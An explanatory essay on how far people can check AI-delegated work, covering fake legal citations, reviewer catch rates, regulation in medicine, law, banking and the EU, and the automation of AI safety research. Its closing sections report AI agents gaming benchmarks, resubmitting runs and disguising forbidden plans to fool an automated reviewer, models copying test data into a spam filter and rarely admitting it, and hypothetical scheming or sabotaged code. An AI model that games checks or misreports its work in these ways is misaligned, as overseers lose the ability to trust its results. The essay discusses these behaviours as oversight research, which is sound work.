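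Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since collected similar decisions from around the world. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 by 17 May 2026. The legal technology vendor Vaquill counted 2,184 in its 10 October update, 1,492 of them in the United States. That is an increase of about five a day, although some may be older decisions that he found late. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, compared with 526 for the whole of 2025. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list for Britain, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). More people now use AI for legal work and courts now look for its errors, so the growth in cases doesn't show that AI is becoming less accurate.

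Missed errors had unusually severe consequences in a New York trademark case. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes how a defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. He had run it through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. After the court challenged him, he filed two more documents with false citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a trial, and in October she awarded a lawyer on the other side $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

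Some lawyers who file invented citations still win because they were right on the merits, Charlotin told AFP (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). But the other party and the court lose time and money.

Consultants have made the same mistake. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a 237-page report to the Australian government. Fahn and Li describe apparent AI errors in the report, including citations to papers that don't exist and a misattributed legal quotation. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references after the government published the report. Fahn and Li acknowledge that the report's broad conclusions may have been defensible. The refund is therefore weak evidence of whether the government should have followed the report's advice, which was harder to check than the citations.

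Anyone can confirm in a few minutes whether a court ruling or academic paper exists, but the people in these cases didn't. A rule that limits AI delegation to checkable work would have allowed all of this work, so its supporters need a stricter version that requires someone to do the check and record it.

Opponents of the restriction can fairly point out that these cases don't count against delegating uncheckable work, because the lawyers could have checked their citations. But opponents also rely on employees' fear of losing their careers to make up for the AI having no such fear. Many lawyers filed citations they hadn't looked up, even though they had a licence and a reputation to lose.

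Supporters of a stakes rule can say that their formula gave the right answer and the lawyers ignored it. If looking up 60 cases takes three hours at $400 an hour, the check costs $1,200. Counting only the $38,877.59 award, that is worth paying if the chance of an invented case is above about 3%. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues found that even specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. But somebody has to apply a stakes rule, and this lawyer kept filing false citations after a warning from the judge.

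### Errors that nobody reports

Charlotin's list includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. He says that it doesn't cover all fake citations. It omits those that nobody noticed and those in cases that settled before a judge ruled.

Most of the recorded errors are also easy to confirm. Legal Reader reports that LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A reader can confirm any of these by looking up the cited ruling. The analysis has no category for stronger arguments that the AI failed to suggest. Hicks (2026) says in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's mistakes range from fake cases to arguments that quietly hurt the client. A client who loses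 because of a weak argument will probably blame the facts, the lawyer or the judge.

Suppose AI-written briefs contain 100 invented cases and 100 arguments that a good lawyer would have replaced. If opposing lawyers find 50 of the invented cases and only one weak argument comes to light, invented cases will make up 98% of the errors on the public record but only half of the actual errors. No estimate of the real proportions seems to exist, because somebody would have to judge a large sample of arguments without knowing who wrote them.

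In the document-editing experiment by Laban and colleagues, about 80% of the damage over 20 edits came from a few failures, each of which lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of 100 during one pair of edits. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least one such failure in about half of its runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. If one pair of edits in ten goes badly wrong, a reviewer who checks two pairs at random has a one-in-five chance of seeing the failure, and otherwise sees good work.

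Better models also made errors that were harder to notice. Weaker models mostly deleted content, so a bookkeeper could catch the damage by counting the entries in a ledger. The strongest models mostly kept the entries but changed their contents, so counting would not reveal the errors.

The results depended heavily on the kind of work, and also on document length. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python programs almost perfectly, but the best model met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved about 91% of 1,000-token documents and about 60% of 10,000-token documents.

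Laban and colleagues used no human reviewers, so their figures measure the damage a reviewer would have to find, not how much of it a reviewer would miss. The models are also improving quickly. After 20 edits, GPT-4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, preserved 71.5%.

There is no equivalent of Charlotin's list for AI advice on strategy. If the appliance maker failed in Brazil, its directors could blame the exchange rate, and a firm that does trace a loss to an AI's advice has little reason to make it public.

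### How far a rule can rely on human review

The experiments support rules that give reviewers an independent source to check the AI's answer against, such as court records, a test suite or the original papers. A firm can require this check and record each one. If the New York lawyer had looked up his 60 citations, he would almost certainly have found the 14 that didn't exist.

Review is much weaker when the reviewer just judges whether the AI's answer seems right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people with the AI's help correctly answered only about a fifth of the questions that the AI alone got wrong. These were hard questions for crowd workers, and a specialist might do better. But at a catch rate that low, review is worth paying for only when errors are expensive, and the firm shouldn't treat the work as checkable.

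Most of these experiments didn't ask the same reviewers to judge human work, so they can't show whether people miss AI's errors more often than one another's. But they are evidence against assuming that adding a reviewer makes AI's work safe.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the work they check and counting how many they find. A reviewer who finds 16 out of 20 has an estimated catch rate of 80%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The firm should mix the planted errors into ordinary work, since people who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully.

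Planting errors works only where somebody knows the right answer, and the experiments have the same limit. Shi and colleagues left out any set of questions without reliable answers, so their results don't measure how well people review a research direction. The appliance maker could plant a wrong import duty in the memo on Brazil to see whether the export manager notices, but not a wrong sales forecast, because nobody at the firm knows the right one.

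## Laws and professional rules that already require checkable results

In some fields, regulators, courts and professional bodies already decide how much people must check an AI's work. Their rules can keep careful firms from losing business to rivals that skip the checks. Some of these rules resemble the checkable-only rule, and others resemble the stakes rule. A rule of responsibility instead lets people delegate whatever they like but makes a named person answer for the result.

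| Who the rules cover | Main requirement | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of US medical software | Doctors can review the basis of each recommendation, or the software counts as a medical device | Checkable-only rule, with regulation as the alternative |
| Lawyers in the US and England | The lawyer answers for the work and must check AI research | Rule of responsibility |
| US banks | The more a model matters, the more rigorously the bank tests it | Stakes rule, but advisory |
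| Users and makers of high-risk AI in the EU | People can oversee the system and override it | Stakes rule, not yet in force |

### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. In 2016, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
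2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and leaves the decision to them.
4. Its developer intends the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the closest thing in current law to a checkable-only rule. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. Developers should tell doctors in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data. For example, a program might list treatments for kidney failure by applying published guidelines to a patient's test results. The doctor can open the guidelines and see whether the list follows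 from them. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test whether doctors can use this information.

The doctor also needs enough time for the review. Under the FDA guidance, a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from device regulation. If the same program predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, it still counts as a device. So does an alarm for sepsis or stroke, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). They explain that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, and more so when they have no time to consider anything else.

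This comes close to the definition of checkable work, which requires a reliable verdict in time. But a doctor can review the basis of a recommendation without being able to judge whether it is right. For example, a doctor can confirm that a drug follows the guidelines and suits the patient's kidneys without knowing whether it will help. The fourth condition also doesn't require the review to take less effort than working out the treatment without the software.

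Software that fails the conditions can still be sold, but it is regulated as a medical device and its maker may first need the FDA's authorisation. In effect, either the doctor can check each recommendation or the regulator checks the product. The regulator's check resembles licensing a doctor, so the law also supports the case for letting AI do uncheckable work once somebody has vetted the AI.

That vetting may be thin, though. 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and just three had evidence on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Some devices, such as those that only measure something on a scan, may not need such a trial. But authorisation usually doesn't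 show that patients do better when doctors use the device.

### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The agency had treated software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment as failing the third condition, because it directs the doctor instead of offering options. The FDA still reads the condition that way, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A program may therefore recommend a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The guidance gives examples of this exception but doesn't define when only one option is appropriate.

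The FDA officials also explain that the agency moved its objection to urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The exception for single recommendations therefore doesn't cover emergencies.

Lawyers and doctors disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software matters. *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (Goodman and Morgan, 2026) describes the revision as relaxing key requirements. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) sees no fundamental shift toward deregulation, since many existing policies remain. The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size, according to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026).

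The change could make review less careful, because a doctor can accept a single recommendation without having to choose between options. But Shi and colleagues found that people shown three possible answers were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes than people shown none. The fourth condition probably matters more than the number of options.

### Whether language models can meet the condition

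A doctor may not be able to review the basis of a language model's recommendation. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, a paper on legal liability for medical AI, argues that the real basis is a long series of word probabilities, which no doctor can usefully inspect. Any explanation the model gives afterwards is only more generated text, and its citations may be false or may be real papers that don't support the claim.

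The objection about probabilities seems too strong. Doctors can't inspect a colleague's brain either, and they judge the colleague's advice by the evidence given for it. The objection about citations is more serious, because a doctor would have to open every source to be sure. The recommendation would be checkable in principle, but few doctors have time to read five papers per patient.

Developers also can't easily keep a general-purpose model within the conditions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act only as unregulated decision support. They then described five emergencies to each model, five times each. GPT-4 behaved like a regulated device in every response, for example by naming a specific treatment, and Llama-3 did so in 52%.

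Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but in their own examples Llama-3 recommended aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin isn't standard treatment for either. Both models date from May 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Even so, the law considers what a developer intends a model to do, and the experiment shows that the model can do something else.

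Compliance by hospitals may also be weak. In *Bridging the gap*, Corso, Kim and colleagues argue that health systems know some of their software falls under FDA oversight, but ambiguous rules and light enforcement let existing practice continue. They want hospitals and companies to publicly disclose which decision software they use. AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* argues instead that the FDA's approach is too strict, and warns that adding an AI tool to a hospital's electronic records could turn the whole records system into a regulated device.

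The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that recommends treatment to patients counts as a device, which fits the rule's logic because patients are less able to judge the advice. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products, and people already ask chatbots about their symptoms. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, call ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical device and say the FDA should be obliged to intervene. If they are right, patients are less protected in practice than health professionals, even though the rules for patient software are stricter.

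### Lawyers

Lawyers may use AI for almost any part of their work, but they remain responsible for that work. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association wrote that lawyers should never rely on AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review," as quoted in LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024). The appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. According to The Bar Examiner's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, using AI to review documents requires more checking than using it to generate ideas.

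The opinion also allows lighter checks for tools made specifically for legal work, particularly if the lawyer has good reason from experience to trust them. Joseph Hollander's *Competence and the Lawyer's Use of GenAI* gives the example of a lawyer who tests a tool by comparing its summaries with some of the documents. If the summaries are accurate, the lawyer may not have to read all the remaining documents.

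Checking a small sample can miss many errors. Suppose a lawyer reads 20 of 500 contracts and finds no mistakes in their summaries. If 14% of all the summaries were wrong, the lawyer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none of the mistakes. So more than 60 of the other 480 summaries could still be wrong. That risk may be acceptable for a first look at a company's contracts, but not if one missed clause could cause a merger to fail.

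An article in the National Law Review calls the advice on legal tools wrong and notes that the Mississippi Bar copied the passage word for word into its own opinion. Magesh and colleagues found that specialist legal research tools often hallucinate, which supports this criticism. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, a lawyer used legal research products and a general chatbot to outline a brief. Colleagues at another firm put the material into the brief without checking it. About nine of the brief's 27 citations contained errors, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. The court-appointed official who handled the dispute ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

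American courts have their own rules for lawyers and can punish violations, whatever the bar association advises. In federal civil cases, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. Only one had used ChatGPT, but the other two had put their names to the filings without checking the citations. The judge thought fines and embarrassment weren't deterring lawyers, since so many similar cases kept appearing. In the New York trademark case of 2026, the court also penalized the client by entering a default judgment.

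The English courts reached a similar position in 2025. In *Ayinde*, a homeless man challenged a London council's refusal to house him while it reviewed his case. His lawyers' written argument cited five cases that didn't exist and, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI use in the legal industry* (2025), misstated the effect of the relevant law. The judge couldn't establish that AI had caused the errors. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that he still ordered the legal team to pay costs and referred them to their regulators. He particularly criticised the solicitors for calling the false citations "cosmetic errors."

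In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a higher-level panel of the High Court considered two cases together, one involving a solicitor who had relied on research his own client had done with AI. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and confirmed that courts can enforce the duties lawyers owe them. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the judges decided against contempt proceedings. But they told law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands these duties, and the court will ask in future cases whether they have taken such measures.

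The English duty to check research is stricter than the American opinion because it applies even when a tool has a good record. But it doesn't restrict lawyers to using AI for work whose results can be checked. A lawyer may still ask an AI whether to settle a case, even though no authoritative source can confirm the answer. The lawyer must then take responsibility for the advice.

Holding lawyers responsible for errors works best for court filings, because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check the citations. A client who receives a bad private memo may never show it to another lawyer. Even for filings, the number of recorded cases of false citations keeps growing, though nobody knows how many lawyers now check their citations because of the sanctions.

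### Banks

American bank regulators were dealing with hard-to-check models long before chatbots existed. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, covered the statistical models banks use to set loan terms or estimate losses. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new version is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

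Under the guidance, a model's importance depends on how much business it affects and what the bank uses it for. Checking should increase with the stakes, so a bank may only need to keep track of an unimportant model but should test an important one rigorously. The people who challenge a model need expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed. The last requirement addresses a common weakness of reviews, in which a junior employee notices a problem but lacks the authority to act on it.

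Banks should also compare a model's output with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 50,000 borrowers, or 1,000 people, will default within a year. If 1,400 default, the bank knows something is wrong, even though it couldn't have checked the forecast for any single borrower beforehand. The comparison wouldn't help a bank that uses AI once to decide whether to buy a rival.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that couldn't test a model's outcomes, for example because it lacked data, was expected to pay more attention to the model's limitations and make sure that senior managers knew about them. It could also restrict the model's use or rely partly on other methods. The 2026 guidance suggests similar precautions when a bank urgently needs to use a model before it has finished testing it. If the appliance maker followed this approach, its directors could still read the AI's memo on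 Brazil, but they would know that nobody could test its forecast and would limit how much money they committed based on it.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Under the guidance, banks should use their general risk management to decide on controls for these systems. According to the consultancy Protiviti (2026), the 2011 version covered them at least implicitly. The exclusion therefore removed some official guidance on the systems whose work is hardest to check. Davis Polk's *Visual memo* reports that the agencies intend to address banks' use of generative AI "in the near future."

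The guidance is also voluntary, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that they will criticise a bank only if its poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Banks therefore have a good method for matching the amount of checking to the stakes, but less pressure to use it on AI.

### The EU AI Act

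The European Union's AI Act sorts AI by how people use it, not by whether anybody can check the result. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Some other systems, including chatbots, mainly have to make clear that they are AI. Most remaining uses face few specific duties.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with stronger measures where the risk is greater. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

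The EU AI Act's general requirement for human oversight depends on the stakes of the work, not on whether the results can be checked. A recruiter can satisfy it by understanding how an AI ranks applicants and being able to reject the ranking, even though she can't find out who would have done the job best. The Act comes much closer to requiring checkable results for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. An organisation generally can't act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although there is an exception for some police and border work.

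The Act classifies AI uses as high-risk mainly for the harm they could do to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the appliance maker's memo isn't high-risk, however much money depends on it. That makes sense if the firm bears its own losses, but it leaves out employees who would lose their jobs if the expansion failed.

An AI in a listed field can also fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance if it only prepares material for a person to assess. This gives developers a reason to describe their products as assistants. EU rules on medical software have a similar weakness, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. They use the software's intended purpose to determine whether it informs a doctor's decision or drives it, but the software's real influence depends on how doctors behave.

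In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So there is no evidence yet of whether companies comply or whether Article 14 improves decisions.

### When sign-off is a formality

A human signature can satisfy many rules even when nobody has judged the work. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off on rejecting more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer flagged them. It reported that they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, which is too little time to weigh a patient's medical record. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payments for routine procedures.

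In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. The experiments on reviewers support his first claim, at least where reviewers have no independent source to check against. His second claim suggests that a useless review can be worse than none, because an organisation that admits nobody checked the work might be more careful about using it.

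EU data protection law restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect somebody. The German credit agency SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, even when a person at the lender has the final say. The court considered the score's actual influence, which is harder to disguise than a product's stated purpose.

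A regulator could start testing sign-off with records of how long reviews take and how often reviewers reject the AI's work, though neither is conclusive. A reviewer who approves 1,000 results out of 1,000 may be careless, or the AI may have made no mistakes. If an independent audit then finds 50 errors in those results, the review did little to catch mistakes. Regulators could also require firms to plant known errors and report how many their reviewers catch, which firms can already do voluntarily.

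Sign-off can be useful even when the review is weak, because it identifies someone a client can sue or a court can punish. That justifies keeping it as a rule of responsibility, but not counting it as a check. Green would go further and require public bodies to produce evidence that their form of human oversight works before they rely on it. An insurer could collect such evidence by having independent doctors reassess a sample of rejected claims. A laboratory could not collect it for a scientist's sign-off on an AI's choice of research direction, because nobody would know for years whether the scientist had approved a bad one.

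## A hard case: handing AI safety research to AI systems

AI developers already have AI systems do much of their safety research. Jan Leike works at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that Claude was by then writing almost all of the research code.

Developers use safety research to decide whether to release a new system, so a wrong result could do enormous harm, and much of the work can't be checked quickly. But AI is speeding up the research that makes AI more capable, and safety research done only by people could fall behind. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, a 2025 talk at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called safe automation of alignment research basically "the key question for solving alignment."

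*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a common plan in which today's AI helps people judge whether the next system is safe, that system helps them judge its successor, and people hand over more of the work each time. If people wrongly judged a system safe at any step, they would be relying on an untrustworthy system to help with the next one.

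### Research with a score and research without one

Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Experts reliably agree on whether a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, was done correctly. They may reasonably disagree about a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply.

The results of some safety research are fairly easy to check. For example, a researcher can measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, by asking the model 1,000 questions with known answers, insisting on a wrong answer each time, and counting how often the model gives in. If a change in training cuts the count from 400 to 200, the change clearly had an effect. But a count like this can't show whether a model that behaves well in every test would still behave well once it was powerful enough to ignore the people testing it. Researchers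 can only argue about that from indirect evidence.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some work improves a measurable score, as with the sycophancy count. Some resembles normal science, where people have to interpret experimental evidence. He calls the rest conceptual research, which experiments and mathematics can do little to test. Einstein's theory of relativity isn't conceptual research under this definition, however original the thinking was, because others could test its predictions.

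Research on making AI more capable also involves ideas that are hard to judge, but a good idea eventually improves benchmark scores. Alignment research may have no equivalent check because, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out, the decisive test would be unsafe to run.

### Leike's case that evaluating research is easier

In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written while he was at OpenAI, Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that produces useful alignment research and then evaluate that research, rather than solve alignment themselves. He expects evaluating the research to be much easier than producing it.

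His best evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. When the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from such experiments, because about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

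Both descriptions can be accurate. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree 62.5% of the time, mostly on rejections. At 77% agreement they do better than chance, but the second committee still rejects 46% of the papers that the first one accepts. A few hours of review therefore provide some information about a paper, though much less than the 77% suggests. Agreement also shows only that reviewers like the same papers, which could still be wrong.

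Leike adds that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be stuck too, because nobody who found a solution could convince anyone else. This is a strong reply to anyone who would trust human safety research but reject the same research from an AI, though it doesn't show that people can evaluate research from either source.

He also accepts important exceptions. A malicious AI could plant a flaw in training code by controlling the code's random numbers, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Reviewers who suspect that code is dangerous can't run it to see what it does, and rewriting it might be easier than finding the flaw. So although he is one of the best-known advocates of automating alignment research, his plan came close to a checkable-only rule. It told people to mistrust the AI's work and discard anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

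By January 2026, Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall, but he reported that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after spending much of 2025 on them. He counts automated alignment research among these tasks but still expects it to work, partly because researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. In other areas, they could write a rubric and tighten it whenever an AI found a way to cheat. They could also have AI systems try many ideas, keep the interesting results and repeat those experiments several times. Repetition would help rule out chance results, but it wouldn't reveal that an experiment had measured the wrong thing.

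If none of this works for research taste, the judgment of what is worth studying, Leike would leave that judgment to people. He says such decisions take up only a small fraction of his field's working time. But the value of the other work depends on them, as the research laboratory's choice of direction shows. In 2022 he said that choosing projects was the task he would least like to give to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

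### Conceptual work and Carlsmith's critics

Carlsmith is reasonably hopeful about safety research that resembles biology or physics. People have a decent record of evaluating such work, and companies will want to automate those sciences anyway, so they will pay to solve the evaluation problems. He worries more about safety research that resembles philosophy or forecasting the far future, which people have a worse record of evaluating.

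In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, one reader argued that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments wouldn't explain the difference, because both would give the same answers. The reader's explanation was that one team had wrongly assumed it was measuring reabsorption. Carlsmith replied that noticing the mistake takes conceptual thinking, but once an AI suggested that explanation, scientists could probably design a test for it. That makes it easier to evaluate than a claim about systems that don't exist yet.

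The reader's next objection is harder to answer. If somebody asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key idea, they can usually check whether an idea it names is right, but they can't check a claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that developers face the same difficulty when they ask an AI for ways to make models more capable, so it doesn't show that safety research is especially hard to automate. The reader roughly agreed. But missing an idea for a faster model leaves the developer with a slower model, while missing a flaw in a safety argument could lead to the release of a dangerous system. So the two kinds of work could deserve different rules even if they are equally hard to check.

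Another critic doubted that commercial pressure would solve the problem of evaluation. In the critic's example, an owner gives an AI $100,000, promises it a reward for turning the money into $1 billion, and waits a year to check for fraud before paying. The owner never has to judge the AI's strategy, because the owner can tell from the money whether it worked. If businesses can automate much of the economy this way, they have little reason to learn how to evaluate reasoning. If an AI can already manage such long projects, as the example assumes, Carlsmith's hope that the market will supply better evaluation looks weaker.

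Carlsmith accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. He therefore also wants norms and laws that restrain the growth of AI capabilities, whether or not automating safety research succeeds.

### Research that looks right and is wrong

A safety project can fail visibly, by finding no solution, or it can produce a convincing solution that doesn't work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* focuses on the second kind of failure and argues that it could happen even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything.

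If a grader misses some errors, training rewards work that merely looks right. A commenter on Leike's earlier proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, warned that selecting strategies that look promising to reviewers also selects strategies that fool them. Wentworth argued against Christiano that a deceptive worker needs only one good hiding place, and his point applies here even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Another commenter replied that nobody knows how large this problem is for alignment research, which still seems right.

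AI systems may also make mistakes that human reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Few human researchers would do that, so reviewers are unlikely to check for it.

The most difficult problem is reaching a final verdict on whether a model is safe. Suppose ten studies look for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, in a new model, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that makes every study fail, the chance that all ten miss the scheming is at least 5%. Each study might be done honestly and carefully, and a reviewer could approve all ten without noticing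 that they depend on the same theory. Studies by copies of one AI model probably share more assumptions than studies by ten human teams.

Science often recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments changed their minds. But a developer that releases a dangerous system because of a mistaken safety verdict may not get a chance to correct it.

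How much this matters depends on what the developer would do without a solution. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault and the developer has a year to fix it. The probabilities below are invented.

| Outcome | People alone | People with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| They find a real fix | 30% | 55% |
| They find nothing and know it | 68% | 35% |
| They accept a fix that doesn't work | 2% | 10% |
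| Dangerous release, if the developer waits for a fix | 2% | 10% |
| Dangerous release, if it releases the model regardless | 70% | 45% |

Using AI researchers makes a developer that would wait five times more likely to release a dangerous model, but makes one that would release the model regardless much safer. So part of the disagreement about automating safety research is about whether developers would wait. People who expect competition to force the release will tolerate more unchecked research than people who think a developer can be made to stop.

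### Automated researchers on ten measurable problems

The strongest evidence for delegating safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had AI agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including sycophancy, deception, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For up to 48 hours, teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the results.

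Each problem had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*share achieved = (new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)*

If a model is honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards, the method has achieved half the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. Shares of 90%, 20% and 10% average 40%, but their geometric mean is only 26%, and a method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

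For all ten problems, the agents' top-scoring method also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly reduced the misbehaviour in longer conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents improved only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over, so several measures seem to have been necessary.

The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 human safety researchers on all seven problems for which the humans made proposals, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to develop one idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They found no benefit from starting the agents on a human researcher's idea, which suggests that human direction adds little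 once there is a good way to score results.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose ten measurable problems, all widely studied failures that already had public benchmarks, and they say the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. A dangerous behaviour that nobody has thought of has no benchmark, and experiments on one that appears only after days of work would be slow. People also supplied much of the judgment when they built the benchmarks. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, whose model did the work, so independent replication would be valuable.

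Even under these conditions, the monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. In others, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the automatic reviewer would approve it. None of the detected cheats became a reported result. But the agents and the final reviewer for cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have missed tricks that seemed normal to the same model. The true rate of cheating may therefore be higher than the 2.4% detected.

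An informal experiment from August 2026 shows how such cheating can enter ordinary work. A developer asked four models to improve a spam filter by adding new examples to its instructions, and showed them the filter's test messages. Copying those messages into the instructions would raise the test score without making the filter better. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied them in 11 of 20 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15 of 20, and the models admitted it in only two of those 26 runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a message. The sample was small and the models weren't the newest.

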